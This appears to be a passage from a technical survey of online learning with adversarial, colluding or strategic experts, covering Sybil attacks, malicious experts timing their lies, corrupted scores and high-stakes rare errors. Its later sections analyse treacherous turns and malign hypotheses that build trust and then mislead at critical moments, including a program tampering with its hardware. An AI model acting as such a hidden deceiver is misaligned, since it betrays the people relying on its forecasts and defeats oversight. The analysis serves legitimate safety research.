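The algorithm gives each expert a second learner, which decides whose rounds should count towards that expert's record. It learns to leave out users whose reports make the record worse, and the main algorithm then has to do nearly as well as the expert on the remaining rounds. With M manipulators and N experts, one version of the bound is of order √(T(M + ln N)), compared with √(T ln N) for the standard bound, so one more manipulator raises the bound about as much as multiplying the number of experts by a constant. The added regret per user is of order √(kα) after k decisions for each user, where α is now the fraction of manipulators. If 1% of users are manipulators, that is about 1 after 100 decisions and about 3 after 1,000, up to a constant factor. Another version of the bound counts only the honest users' rounds, so manipulators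 can't raise it by submitting more data.

### Colluders and free entry

All these bounds get worse as the number of dishonest participants grows, and on the internet a new participant may cost almost nothing. Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about the weather registers 1,024 accounts, one for each possible sequence of rainy and dry days over ten days, and each account predicts its sequence with certainty. After ten days, one account has a perfect record and the other 1,023 have lost all their weight. An honest forecaster who gave the actual weather a probability of 80% each day has kept 0.8^10, or 10.7%, of its starting weight. If every account started with as much weight as the honest forecaster, the lucky account now has 90% of the total weight.

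A fixed prior weight prevents this. If the attacker must divide one starting weight among the 1,024 accounts, the survivor has less than 1% of the total after ten days, exactly the share that a single expert who said 50% every day would have. In a Bayesian mixture, splitting a hypothesis into a thousand copies, each with a thousandth of its weight, doesn't change the forecasts, so only the colluders' total weight matters.

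If newcomers start with their own weight, each doubling of the pool adds only one bit to the honest expert's bound, but attackers can keep doubling the pool indefinitely if accounts are free. Resnick and Sami's lower bound implies that a recommender that withstands an unlimited number of fake identities must discard all information from genuine raters. Their proof uses attackers who guess at random, because a lucky guesser is hard to distinguish from an informed rater until there are many ratings.

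Colluders can also transfer credit to each other. In the influence limiter, one identity could make a prediction worse so that a partner earns credit by correcting it. The partner gains only what the first identity loses, so a fixed set of identities can't increase its total credit this way. But an attacker who can keep registering new identities can add to the total, because each starts with a balance of c/n that it can transfer.

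A system can keep admitting new experts without letting the total weight grow unbounded if it gives later arrivals less starting weight. If the i-th arrival starts with a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), the starting weights sum to at most 1, however many experts arrive. An honest expert who arrives millionth then starts with a weight of about 2^-40, a handicap of about 40 bits, however many of the earlier arrivals were fake. The universal prior has no newcomers because it includes every program from the beginning. A later section discusses how much of its weight belongs to malign programs.

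Christiano's dissertation uses friendships to make fake accounts less effective. An attacker can create a million accounts much more easily than a million friendships with honest people. If every user has d friends, the dissertation replaces the number of manipulators in the bound with the sum of two quantities. The first is the number of friendships between honest users and manipulators, divided by d. The second is a term of order (ln d)/d for every account in the system. Fake accounts still add to the bound, but each adds much less. When honest users have few dishonest friends, the bound can be useful even if each user makes only one decision.

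Deposits are another possibility. The 2014 preprint concedes that its bounds are too loose to discourage an attacker with many fake accounts. It suggests that a new user pay at least ρ before each interaction with an established one, and perhaps get the money back if the interaction goes well. This deposit covers the most harm that one interaction can do, which neither a regret bound nor an influence limit does. But users stop paying deposits once they are established, and can then do harm as the malign expert with a 170-bit lead could. The dissertation still lists entry fees as an open problem.

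### Traders with limited budgets

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Computer programs called *traders* buy and sell shares every day, while a *deductive process* publishes more and more proved statements. A trader that spots mispriced shares makes money, and with more money it can move the prices further, so its wealth plays the role of an expert's weight.

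*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same framework, defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. Every deductive process has a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

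The construction handles free entry much as shrinking starting weights do. It lists all efficient traders and admits one more each day. For the k-th trader and every whole-number budget b, it blocks trades that could take the trader's total losses past b dollars, so the trader can stake only that budget and its winnings. It then scales the trades by 2^(−k−b) and adds them all up into one "supertrader". On day n, it sets prices at which the supertrader can gain at most 2^−n dollars.

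The supertrader's total gain is therefore at most one dollar. The scaled losses add up to at most two dollars, so the k-th trader with a limit of b dollars can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the twentieth trader with a one-dollar limit, that is about six million dollars. This bound holds whatever the other traders want, but it depends on the trader's position in an arbitrary list.

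The criterion itself contains no such number. It rules out unlimited winnings in the long run but allows any finite amount. *Logical Induction* includes a proof that changing the prices on finitely many days never stops a market from being a logical inductor. A malign trader could make money for a thousand days by correcting prices, then spend it all pushing one important price the wrong way on day 1,001, and the market would still satisfy the criterion.

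The criterion does restrict a trader that keeps doing this. Suppose a second, efficient trader can recognise distorted prices as they occur, and the deductive process eventually settles the bets. If distortions above some fixed size continued forever, the second trader could bet against them one at a time, waiting for each bet to settle, and its profits would grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so such distortions must eventually stop, but it doesn't bound when they stop or how many occur first.

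## How standard algorithms fare against a strategic expert

An expert that wants to maximize the learner's total loss has to limit its lies, because each one reduces its weight, and an expert with no weight can't do any damage. The best times to lie depend on how the learner updates its weights, and above all on whether the learning rate stays fixed or shrinks over time.

### One honest expert and one malicious expert

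Etesami and colleagues and Bayraktar and colleagues analyse the two-expert model from the first section. Every prediction and outcome is 0 or 1. The honest expert is right with probability μ, independently in each round, and the malicious expert knows μ as well as the outcomes. The learner uses multiplicative weights with penalty factor β and incurs the absolute loss. If p is the malicious expert's share of the weight, a round can go four ways:

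| Malicious expert | Honest expert | Learner's loss | Malicious expert's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| lies | right | p | falls |
| lies | wrong | 1 | stays the same |
| tells the truth | wrong | 1 − p | rises |
| tells the truth | right | 0 | stays the same |

Each expert's share of the total weight changes only when the experts disagree, because when both are wrong, their weights shrink by the same factor. As a benchmark, a learner that ignored the malicious expert would lose 1 − μ per round on average, or 0.20 when μ = 0.8.

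Etesami and colleagues prove that if the malicious expert must decide before the game starts when to lie, it can hardly do better than to lie in every round. Compared with always lying, the best plan raises the learner's expected loss by a factor of only 1 + O(√(ln T/T)), which tends to 1 as the number of rounds, T, grows. With β = ½ and equal starting weights, the share of the weight held by an expert that always lies starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on each time the honest expert is right. These shares add up to less than 1.27 however long the game lasts, so over 1,000 rounds with μ = 0.8 the learner loses about 201.3 in expectation, against 200 for the honest expert alone.

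Etesami and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights is "not very robust" because a naive liar does nearly as much harm as a clever one. But both do very little harm. An expert that can't react to events adds almost nothing to the learner's losses beyond those caused by the honest expert's own mistakes.

In short games, the expert has somewhat better plans. For μ = 0.8, one of them repeats a cycle of one lie and four truths for the first half of the game, then lies in every round of the second half. A lie lowers the expert's weight by one step with probability 0.8, and each truth raises it by one step with probability 0.2, so the cycle keeps the weight roughly level. In simulations of 10 to 26 rounds, this kind of plan did about as well as the best possible one.

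The malicious expert also relies on its knowledge of the outcomes. Etesami and colleagues show that when the outcome sequence is arbitrary and unknown to the expert, the expert's best policy is to toss a coin in each round.

### Adapting to the honest expert's mistakes

A malicious expert that sees the results of each round before choosing its next move can do more damage than one that fixes its plan in advance. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, but the expert's share depends only on how many disagreements it has won and lost, so after t rounds there are only about 2t possible shares. Etesami and colleagues compute the best policy by working backwards from the last round, which takes on the order of T³ steps for a game of T rounds. They have no formula for this policy, but in their simulations its advantage over fixed plans keeps growing with the length of the game.

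Bayraktar and colleagues prove that this advantage persists in the long run. With a fixed β, the best adaptive policy raises the learner's average loss above 1 − μ, but not above 1 − μ². For μ = 0.8, these bounds are 0.20 and 0.36.

The lower bound comes from a strategy with two states. The malicious expert lies when its share of the total weight is at the higher of two values and tells the truth when it is at the lower. With β = 1/2 and equal starting weights, the two values are 1/2 and 1/3.

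- At 1/2, the expert lies. With probability 0.8 the honest expert is right, the learner loses 1/2, and the share drops to 1/3. With probability 0.2 both are wrong, the learner loses 1, and the share stays at 1/2. The expected loss is 0.60.
- At 1/3, the expert tells the truth. With probability 0.8 both are right and nothing changes. With probability 0.2 the honest expert is wrong, the learner loses 2/3, and the share returns to 1/2. The expected loss is 0.133.

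In the long run, the share is 1/2 in a fifth of the rounds and 1/3 in the rest, so the average loss is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.133 = 0.227.

The malicious expert gains by lying when the learner trusts it more and telling the truth when the learner trusts it less. A lie that contradicts the honest expert adds 1/2 to the learner's loss, while the truthful prediction that later restores the lost weight saves the learner only 1/3. Each of these events happens in 16% of rounds, so the learner's excess loss is 0.16 × (1/2 − 1/3), or about 0.027 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses about 2,267 and each expert about 2,000. The malicious expert is wrong exactly as often as the honest one, so the learner couldn't identify it from its error rate alone.

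The learner's regret here grows in proportion to T, so a learner with a fixed penalty factor is not no-regret. This doesn't contradict the regret theorem, because the bound from the second section, (ln N)/η + ηT/8, also grows in proportion to T when η is fixed. The table compares the damage the bound allows with the damage the two-state strategy does, again starting from equal weights with μ = 0.8.

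| Penalty factor β | Excess loss per round from the strategy | Excess per round the bound allows (η/8) | One-off allowance (ln 2)/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.288 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.087 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0042 | 0.013 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 69 |

A harsher penalty is worse against this opponent because it widens the gap between the expert's share when it lies and its share when it makes up for the lie. A milder penalty narrows the gap, but the algorithm then takes longer to identify a bad expert.

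For β = ½, the same bound limits the long-run average loss to 0.287, which is tighter than the ceiling of 0.36. The 0.36 ceiling doesn't depend on β, and it matters when penalties are severe. If β is 0.01 and the malicious expert starts with ten elevenths of the weight, the two-state strategy already produces an average loss of 0.33.

These calculations concern a single honest expert. Etesami and colleagues also simulated four honest experts with one malicious one. When the four were equally accurate, the learner's loss was very close to its loss with one honest expert holding their combined weight. When their accuracies differed, the two losses were further apart.

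### Shrinking the learning rate

If the learner lowers η as the game goes on, the gap between the two states closes and the cycle stops raising the learner's long-run average loss. Bayraktar and colleagues set η to √(8 ln 2/t) in round t and apply the textbook regret bound for that rate. Over 10,000 rounds with μ = 0.8, the learner's expected loss is at most 2,118, whatever the malicious expert does. That is at most 0.012 per round above 0.20, and after a million rounds the excess is at most 0.0012 per round. The long-run average therefore returns to 0.20. This is the lowest the learner can guarantee, because it can't do better against a malicious expert that always lies.

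However, the guarantee depends on how the learner applies the new rate. In the textbook algorithm, each round's weights are e^(−ηL), where L is an expert's total loss so far and η is the current rate, so old and new mistakes count equally. The rule in Bayraktar and colleagues' paper instead multiplies the previous weight by a factor based on the current rate, so a mistake from an early round, when the rate was high, counts for more than a recent one. The textbook theorem doesn't cover this rule, and a patient expert can exploit it.

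Suppose the malicious expert tells the truth for 6,400 rounds and lies for the remaining 3,600. The honest expert makes about 1,280 mistakes in the first part. Under the multiplying rule, these mistakes count for about as much as the 2,880 later rounds in which the liar is wrong and the honest expert is right. The liar therefore keeps most of the weight until near the end, and the learner loses roughly 3,500, or 0.35 per round. Under the textbook rule, the liar's lead of 1,280 is gone after about 1,600 lies. The learner then follows the honest expert for the last 2,000 rounds and loses about 2,000 in total, the same as the honest expert.

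Even with the textbook rule, the learner follows the expert's 1,600 lies almost completely. This is possible because a shrinking learning rate limits only the net damage, and the expert's help in the first 6,400 rounds offset the lies.

### Experts who only want weight

Most strategic experts, like the pollsters in the first section, want influence and don't intend harm. An algorithm is *incentive-compatible* if an expert who wants weight does best by reporting its true belief.

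Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that experts want to maximize their own weight, before the learner rescales the weights to sum to one. They prove that an update rule is then incentive-compatible if and only if it is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. Quadratic loss, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, gives such a rule, so standard multiplicative weights is already incentive-compatible with this loss. This holds even if experts collude to maximize their combined weight, because the expected total is highest when each expert reports truthfully.

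Absolute loss is harder because it leads experts to round their reports. As the first section explained, an expert who believes the chance of rain is 49% reports zero. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show how much this can hurt a learner that must answer yes or no. In their example, one expert always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and each outcome is the opposite of the learner's answer. The learner is wrong in all T rounds, and the better expert in at most half of them. But whenever an expert's report is wrong, its real belief was almost 50–50, so its true loss was only about one half. The better expert's true loss is therefore at most about T/4, which makes the learner's loss at least about four times as large. If the experts reported their beliefs, the learner could guarantee a factor close to 2.

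Better scoring improves the factor from 4 to 2 + √2, or about 3.4, and a randomized learner can reach 2.62. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that, under mild technical conditions, no algorithm has vanishing regret against the experts' true beliefs for absolute loss. This is partly because any proper rule must give a better score to an expert who always says 50% than to one who alternates between completely right and completely wrong, although their absolute losses are equal, so the weights no longer rank experts by absolute loss.

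Freeman and colleagues argue that an expert's influence depends on its *share* of the total weight, which changes its incentives even under quadratic loss. Suppose one of three experts believes the chance of rain is 50%, and the other two report 0%. If it rains, the other two lose weight, so each unit of the first expert's weight becomes a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore prefers to have more weight when it rains, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its best report is about 50.8%, slightly above its true belief.

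The proposed remedy, Weighted-Score Update, multiplies each expert's share by 1 − η(ℓ − ℓ̄), where ℓ is the expert's loss and ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss of the pool. The shares still sum to one without rescaling, and an expert's next share falls linearly with its own loss, so truthful reporting is optimal under any proper loss between 0 and 1. Regret over T rounds with N experts is at most 2√(T ln N), which is 526 for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, compared with 186 for the standard algorithm given the same reports. On forecasts of 267 American football games, the new rule performed almost identically to a standard multiplicative rule, but a version of multiplicative weights tuned for quadratic loss beat both.

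That result covers experts who look only one round ahead. An expert who plans further can sometimes gain by misreporting, though only slightly in the examples Freeman and colleagues construct. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that experts who plan ahead still report nearly truthfully under popular algorithms. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) summarizes the earlier bounds: regret stays of order √(T ln N), and no sensible expert's report differs from its true belief by more than order 1/√T. Over 10,000 rounds, that limits the difference to about one percentage point, up to a constant factor.

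*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gave the first no-regret algorithm that achieves exact truthfulness from non-myopic experts, which had been an open problem. Before each forecast, the learner holds a fresh lottery for every past round. In each lottery, it draws one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss in that round. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. A report affects only the chance of one point in each lottery for its round, so an expert who regards the rounds as independent can't gain by planning reports across rounds.

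Exact truthfulness raises the regret bound to order √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, √(TN) is 3,162, about twelve times √(T ln N). Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful algorithm can do much better, but they haven't proved it. If the learner sees only the report of the expert it follows, their bound is of order T^(2/3)N^(1/3), again up to a logarithmic factor.

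Incentive compatibility doesn't remove the motive to lie for an expert that values weight as a means to something else. In these models, an expert's payoff is its weight or its chance of selection, and doesn't include the harm its forecasts do. An incentive-compatible algorithm gives a malign expert good reason to be truthful while it builds up weight, but that reason disappears when a particular false forecast is worth more to the expert than the weight it would lose.

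### Falsified scores

An adversary can also falsify the experts' recorded losses without changing their predictions. In the corruption model from the first section, the adversary's budget counted the largest change in each round. *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts* (Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies a looser budget, under which the adversary may change each expert's recorded losses by a total of C, in different rounds for different experts.

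Sima and colleagues prove that even when one expert has no true loss, the learner's worst-case true loss is of order C ln N. Their hard example uses blocks of C rounds. In each block, half of the remaining experts are always wrong, but the record shows them as perfect. The learner can't distinguish them from the good half until the block ends, so it loses at least 1/2 per round on average. The learner can then identify the bad half from the record, and the next block starts with the good half. With C = 100 and 1,000 experts, the adversary can run nine such blocks on 512 of the experts, which gives an expected loss of 450. It does this without falsifying any expert's record in more than 100 rounds. The example in the first section, with the same number but the stricter budget, gave a loss of about 50.

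A learner that knows C can match the order of this limit by using multiplicative weights with η = 1/C. If it doesn't know C and uses a constant rate, its loss can grow in proportion to C². Lowering the rate smoothly as recorded losses accumulate, which is close to what defeated the malicious expert above, does not match the limit either. For any exponent below 3/2, Sima and colleagues construct games in which the loss under this method is at least of order C raised to that exponent.

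Restarting works better. The smallest total recorded loss in the pool can't exceed C, because the perfect expert's record is off by at most C. The learner uses this total as an estimate of C. Each time the total doubles, the learner resets all the weights to be equal and continues with a lower learning rate. Its loss is then at most of order C ln C ln N. In simulations with 16 to 4,096 experts, the restarting learner's loss grew roughly as C^1.03, while the loss of a learner that adjusted its rate smoothly grew roughly as C^1.44.

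In the proof, the smooth learner fails because differences in weight build up while the rate is high, and lowering the rate later doesn't remove them. The learner therefore keeps trusting experts who are now wrong but whose records look clean. The patient expert exploited the same feature of the multiplying rule. A restart erases these differences, along with any weight that honest experts have earned.

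When no expert is perfect, the regret bound also depends on the best expert's true loss, L*. If the learner knows L* and the adversary's budget, C, its regret against true losses is at most of order √(C(C + L*) ln N) + C ln N. The adversary's budget therefore matters more when the best expert makes many mistakes.

### Averaging log odds

Each learner described above either averages the experts' probabilities or picks one expert at a time. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) considers *logarithmic pooling*, which averages the experts' log odds instead. If one expert gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives 50%, a plain average with equal weights is about 25%, while the logarithmic pool is about 3%. The lower figure makes sense when confident experts have strong evidence, because an expert who says 50% may have none.

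A confident liar benefits from the same feature. Neyman and Roughgarden describe a game of T rounds in which the learner starts by giving one of two experts at least half of the weight. That expert gives the actual outcome a probability of e^(−T), and the other gives it 50%. The pool's probability is at most about e^(−T/2), so the learner loses at least about T/2 nats in one round. The other expert loses 0.69 nats and predicts perfectly from then on. The learner can never catch up, so one lie makes its regret grow in proportion to T. A Bayesian mixture with equal weights would have given the outcome at least 25% and lost no more than 1.39 nats.

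To rule out such games, Neyman and Roughgarden assume that every expert is *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives an outcome a 10% chance, that outcome has a 10% chance given the expert's report. An adversary may still choose how informative the experts are and how their forecasts relate to one another. Under this assumption, their algorithm has expected regret of order √T log T against the best fixed set of pooling weights, which is at least as good as the best single expert. Approximate calibration is enough if no expert understates the chance of any outcome by more than a constant factor.

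Within these rules, an expert can be unhelpful by hiding what it knows and reporting only the average frequency of rain, but it can't tell a confident lie, so the guarantee doesn't cover hostile experts. A good track record doesn't make the guarantee apply, because the assumption must hold in every round. Suppose an expert has been accurate for years and holds 90% of the weight, then gives one chance in a billion to an event that the honest expert puts at 80%. The logarithmic pool gives the event about one chance in 110 million, whereas a plain weighted average gives it 8%.

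## Rare errors at high-stakes moments

A regret bound adds up losses, and a loss measures only how wrong a forecast was, not what people did because of it. The *stakes* of a round are the harm a completely wrong forecast would do in that round, so the harm in any round is the stakes multiplied by the loss. When stakes vary widely, a learner can have a small total loss and still do enormous harm.

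### One wrong forecast in a thousand

Suppose a learner combines the forecasts of one honest and one malign expert for 1,000 rounds, using multiplicative weights with absolute loss and a learning rate tuned for that length. A completely wrong forecast does one unit of harm in any of the first 999 rounds and a million units in the last. The malign expert is wrong only in the last round, while the honest expert is wrong in 100 of the earlier rounds but right in the last.

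| | Total loss | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 100 | 100 |
| Malign expert | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Learner | 10.6 | about 999,400 |

By the last round the malign expert has 99.94% of the weight, so the learner is almost completely wrong, but this adds just under 1 to its total loss because losses are capped at 1 per round. The learner's total loss is still 89 lower than the honest expert's. It is 9.6 higher than that of the malign expert, which is the comparator because its total loss is lowest, and this is within the bound of 18.6. The harm is a million times the malign expert's share of the weight, or about 999,400, which is nearly ten thousand times the harm the honest expert would have done alone. Even if the honest expert had made no mistakes, the two experts would have entered the last round with equal weights, and the harm would have been 500,000.

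An expert may earn its weight through accurate predictions that have nothing to do with the important decisions. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano imagines a predictor that is guaranteed to do as well in total as any strategy a human could follow. The predictor can predict some trivial detail of the data that looks random to humans. Each time it does, it earns a "point", which offsets one completely wrong prediction at an important decision. If there are more such details than important decisions, the predictor can get every important one wrong and still meet the guarantee. Christiano calls this behaviour "very unnatural", and it would be strange in a predictor that simply makes mistakes, but a malign hypothesis has a motive for it.

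Abram Demski, an agent-foundations researcher, argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that having good reason to believe a prior is nearly the best available for prediction doesn't justify trusting it for decisions. Rare errors can be catastrophic when an adversary selects them, even if the same number of random errors would be tolerable. In the example, a single error in the 1,000 rounds causes about 1,001 units of expected harm if it falls on a random round, but up to a million if the malign expert picks the round.

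Demski wants a formal property that would rule out *treacherous turns*, in which a system performs well during training and then competently pursues unwanted goals once deployed. A sufficiently strong guarantee of accuracy on new cases would rule them out, but a guarantee that errors are very rare would not, since an error could still come at a very important time. Demski therefore lists *importance-weighted* accuracy as another candidate, but doesn't propose a way to guarantee it.

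### Multiplying each loss by its stakes

For a no-regret learner, the obvious repair is to multiply each loss by the stakes of its round, so that the total measures harm. If the stakes in round t are sₜ, losses in that round range from 0 to sₜ instead of 0 to 1. In the multiplicative-weights proof, the term η²/8 becomes η²sₜ²/8, and the other steps go through as before. With the best learning rate, the learner's harm exceeds that of any expert by at most

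√(½ ln N · Σ sₜ²)

If every round has stakes of 1, this is the original bound. In the example, the last round contributes 10¹² to the sum and the other 999 rounds together contribute 999. The bound is about 589,000 units, and it doubles if the last round's stakes double.

The repair changes the best learning rate to about 0.0000024, so the honest expert's 100 mistakes in ordinary rounds barely reduce its weight. The two experts have almost equal weight going into the last round, and the harm falls from 999,400 to about 500,000. But the learner now makes almost no use of what happens in ordinary rounds. An expert that was wrong in all 999 of them would keep 99.8% of its weight.

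No algorithm can remove the dependence on the largest stakes. *Scale-Free Online Learning* (2016) includes a lower bound on regret that holds for every algorithm. The bound is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared loss sizes, and a single huge loss dominates that sum.

The repair works when high-stakes rounds recur. Suppose the pool has 1,000 experts, one of whom is always right, and K rounds have the maximum stakes while the rest hardly matter. We can then read the bound as a number of completely wrong forecasts in those K rounds.

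| Critical rounds (K) | Complete failures the bound allows | Share of critical rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | no protection |
| 10 | 5.9 | 59% |
| 100 | 19 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 186 | 1.9% |

The guarantee is somewhat useful to a hospital that makes 10,000 similar critical decisions, although 186 failures is a lot, and useless to someone who faces only one.

The forum post *Online learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* considers more extreme stakes. In a *bandit* problem, the learner chooses one option per round and normally sees only that option's result. The post treats a catastrophe that is certain to happen as 1/τ times as bad as the best ordinary reward is good, where τ may be as small as 10⁻²⁰. A standard bandit algorithm's regret then includes what the post calls "an unacceptable factor of 1/τ".

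When a mistake is irreparable, vanishing average regret is the wrong goal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Suppose a learner's regret, measured as the added chance of catastrophe in each round, sums to √T over T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds the total is 100, or an average of 1% per round, and the average keeps shrinking as T grows. But with a 1% risk in every round, the chance of getting through all 10,000 without catastrophe is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. To keep the overall chance of catastrophe at 1%, the average risk per round must be about one in a million.

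Plaut and colleagues therefore require *subconstant* regret, meaning total regret goes to zero as T grows. They observe that adopting the usual goal implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible, because any number of serious mistakes is acceptable as long as average regret goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets the same target and notes that it also makes sense for irreversible damage that accumulates without any single catastrophic event.

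### Two hypotheses that agree until the critical round

A learner that must always answer and has only its hypotheses to rely on cannot guarantee subconstant regret. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and have made identical forecasts in every round before the critical one. In that round, one says it will certainly rain and the other says it will certainly stay dry. The past data are the same whether or not it rains, so the learner must give rain the same probability q in both cases. Its absolute loss is 1 − q if it rains and q if it stays dry. These add up to 1, so the loss is at least one half in one of the two cases.

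Suppose two hypotheses agreed in every past round but now disagree in a round with stakes of a million, and either could be correct. Any algorithm does at least 500,000 of harm in one of the two cases. Picking an answer at random gives the same result in expectation. More rounds beforehand don't help if the hypotheses agree in all of them, and neither does a different loss function, because no past losses distinguish the two. If ten hypotheses give ten different answers, the algorithm gives some answer a probability of at most 10%, and if that answer is correct, the expected loss is at least 90% of the stakes.

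A forecast of 50% can still be useful. A farmer who leaves the hay out only when the chance of rain is below 10% will bring it in at 50%. When one mistake is much worse than the other, as here, a malign hypothesis has to push the honest one's weight below about 10% to cause the worse mistake. This protection disappears when both mistakes are equally bad, as for a doctor who must give one of two drugs and knows that the wrong one is fatal.

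The same argument limits a remedy that Christiano suggests for the predictor that earns points. He suggests holding the predictor to a stricter standard by comparing it with modified versions of itself, such as a team that generally uses its forecasts but defaults to human judgement on important decisions. In the 1,000-round example, the team is a third expert that copies the malign one on ordinary days and the honest one in the critical round. But the malign expert and the team have identical records when the critical round arrives, so the learner splits its weight between them and still does about 500,000 units of harm.

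The team does help if there are further critical rounds. Suppose the learner is a Bayesian mixture of the three with equal prior weights, and the team is always right and certain. Then the mixture can give the actual outcome a probability below 50% at most once, because each such prediction loses more than one bit and its total loss can't exceed 1.585 bits. The remedy can therefore reduce an unlimited number of failures at important moments to one, though even one may be too many. Christiano calls the stricter standard "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least".

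A learner can do better if it doesn't have to act in every round. In *Online learning 3*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, some rounds are *exploration steps*, in which the learner sees the reward and risk of its chosen option without carrying it out. The learner caps the penalty for risk at a value z and trains on the capped penalties, so the factor of 1/τ drops out. It explores more often when the estimated risk is higher, and always explores when the true penalty would exceed the cap, so it never acts on a choice whose harm the cap understates. With a million rounds and τ = 10⁻²⁰, the post's settings give a cap of 10, so the learner always explores when the risk is above 10⁻¹⁹.

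Both the regret and the number of exploration steps are then of order T^(5/6), whatever the value of τ. For a million rounds that is 100,000, up to a constant and a factor that depends on the number of options. The proof assumes that some option never carries any risk, and that the learner's risk estimates are never too low and not too high overall. Supplying such estimates already solves much of the problem, because a malign expert's best opportunity is a danger that nobody has noticed. A later section covers asking a trusted person, which plays a similar role to exploration.

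### When nobody knows the stakes in advance

A learner often discovers how much a forecast mattered only after making it. In *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz prove bounds for this case that require no advance knowledge of the payoffs, not even their range. Some algorithms are also *scale-free*, which *Lipschitz and Comparator-Norm Adaptivity in Online Learning* (2020) defines to mean that multiplying every loss by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged, while the regret bound should grow by that factor. For example, a scale-free algorithm makes the same forecasts whether harm is measured in dollars or in cents.

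*Parameter-free Mirror Descent* (2022) explains that scale-free algorithms have a practical advantage because their regret bounds depend on the largest losses that actually occur. An algorithm that relies on a user's estimate of those losses may do much worse if the estimate is poor.

With these methods, the user doesn't have to guess the largest stakes, but the bound still depends on them. In the 1,000-round example, an adaptive learner sees only stakes of 1 for 999 rounds. It learns at roughly the ordinary rate and gives nearly all of the weight to the malign expert, so the harm is close to a million. A learner that knew the last round's stakes from the start would have given the two experts almost equal weight, which would have halved the harm.

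Sometimes nobody measures the stakes even afterwards, and the learner has to use an estimate. The bound then limits only the estimated harm. If someone rates the last round at 1,000 when its true stakes are a million, an apparent harm of 500 in that round is really 500,000. A malign expert can therefore do the most harm by lying in rounds whose stakes are underestimated. Plaut and colleagues point out a further difficulty when losses represent the chance of a catastrophe, which is that people observe whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was.

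A malign expert that models the world well enough to gain weight can usually tell which forecasts matter. If it couldn't, its errors would fall on important and unimportant rounds alike, and an ordinary regret bound would limit the expected harm, which would be the expert's loss times the average stakes.

### Do error bounds rule out malign hypotheses?

Two commenters on Cole Wyeth's April 2025 post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagree directly on this question. One defends a computable version of Solomonoff's method, which gives equal prior weight to all programs up to a fixed length and running time. The method's total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor in the pool by at most that predictor's complexity in bits. The other commenter asks how anyone can know that the resulting predictor will generalize well and have no goals of its own. The first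 replies, "Because we have the prediction error bounds."

The second commenter objects that these bounds don't help because they are asymptotic or average-case. If the search first finds a program that is itself a learner with a better prior, the method will stick with that program. If the program has goals, it can wait indefinitely before making a false prediction that serves them. The commenter offers perhaps $400 for a post explaining why error bounds rule this out. The first commenter answers that the bound covers the predictor's total error over all data points. The second already knew this, and replies that malign programs "exist well below the bound" and can time their deliberate errors carefully.

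The first commenter is right that the bound is a finite limit on the total and that it applies from the first round.

Whether the method will "stick with" a malign program depends on the learner. If a learner follows only the simplest program consistent with the data, and that program is malign, the learner will follow it completely until its first wrong prediction. A Bayesian mixture keeps the true program in the pool, so in every round it gives the outcome that program predicts a probability at least as large as the program's current weight.

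The guarantee limits the mixture's total error but not when the errors occur, so error budget left unused early can be used later. Suppose the true program predicts every outcome with certainty. Each round in which the mixture gives the actual outcome less than 1% then uses more than 6.64 bits, so a budget of 1,000 bits allows at most 150 of these errors. That is a negligible fraction of a billion predictions, but the errors could affect every decision that matters to the people using the predictor.

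The commenter claims that malign programs can lie and "survive for a long time", but doesn't mention that to lie confidently and repeatedly, they must start with far more weight than the true program. If a malign program and the true one share the weight equally, the mixture still gives the actual outcome at least 50%. If the malign program gives that outcome only 1%, it is left with about 1% of the weight. To repeat lies this confident, malign programs need an initial advantage of about 6.6 bits for each lie. A later section considers whether they start with that much weight.

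So the error bound limits how many times malign hypotheses can decisively mislead the learner, but it doesn't rule those hypotheses out. The limit depends on how much weight they start with. The floor is also less reassuring when the stakes are very high. Guaranteeing at most one unit of harm in a round with stakes of a million requires the true program to have 99.9999% of the weight, and the learner can't check whether it does.

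The second commenter also mentions false predictions about options that people are unlikely to choose, which the next section covers. These predictions are never checked against an outcome, so they don't use up any of the budget. The first commenter concedes that the bound also assumes programs only output predictions, whereas a real program might interfere with the hardware it runs on.

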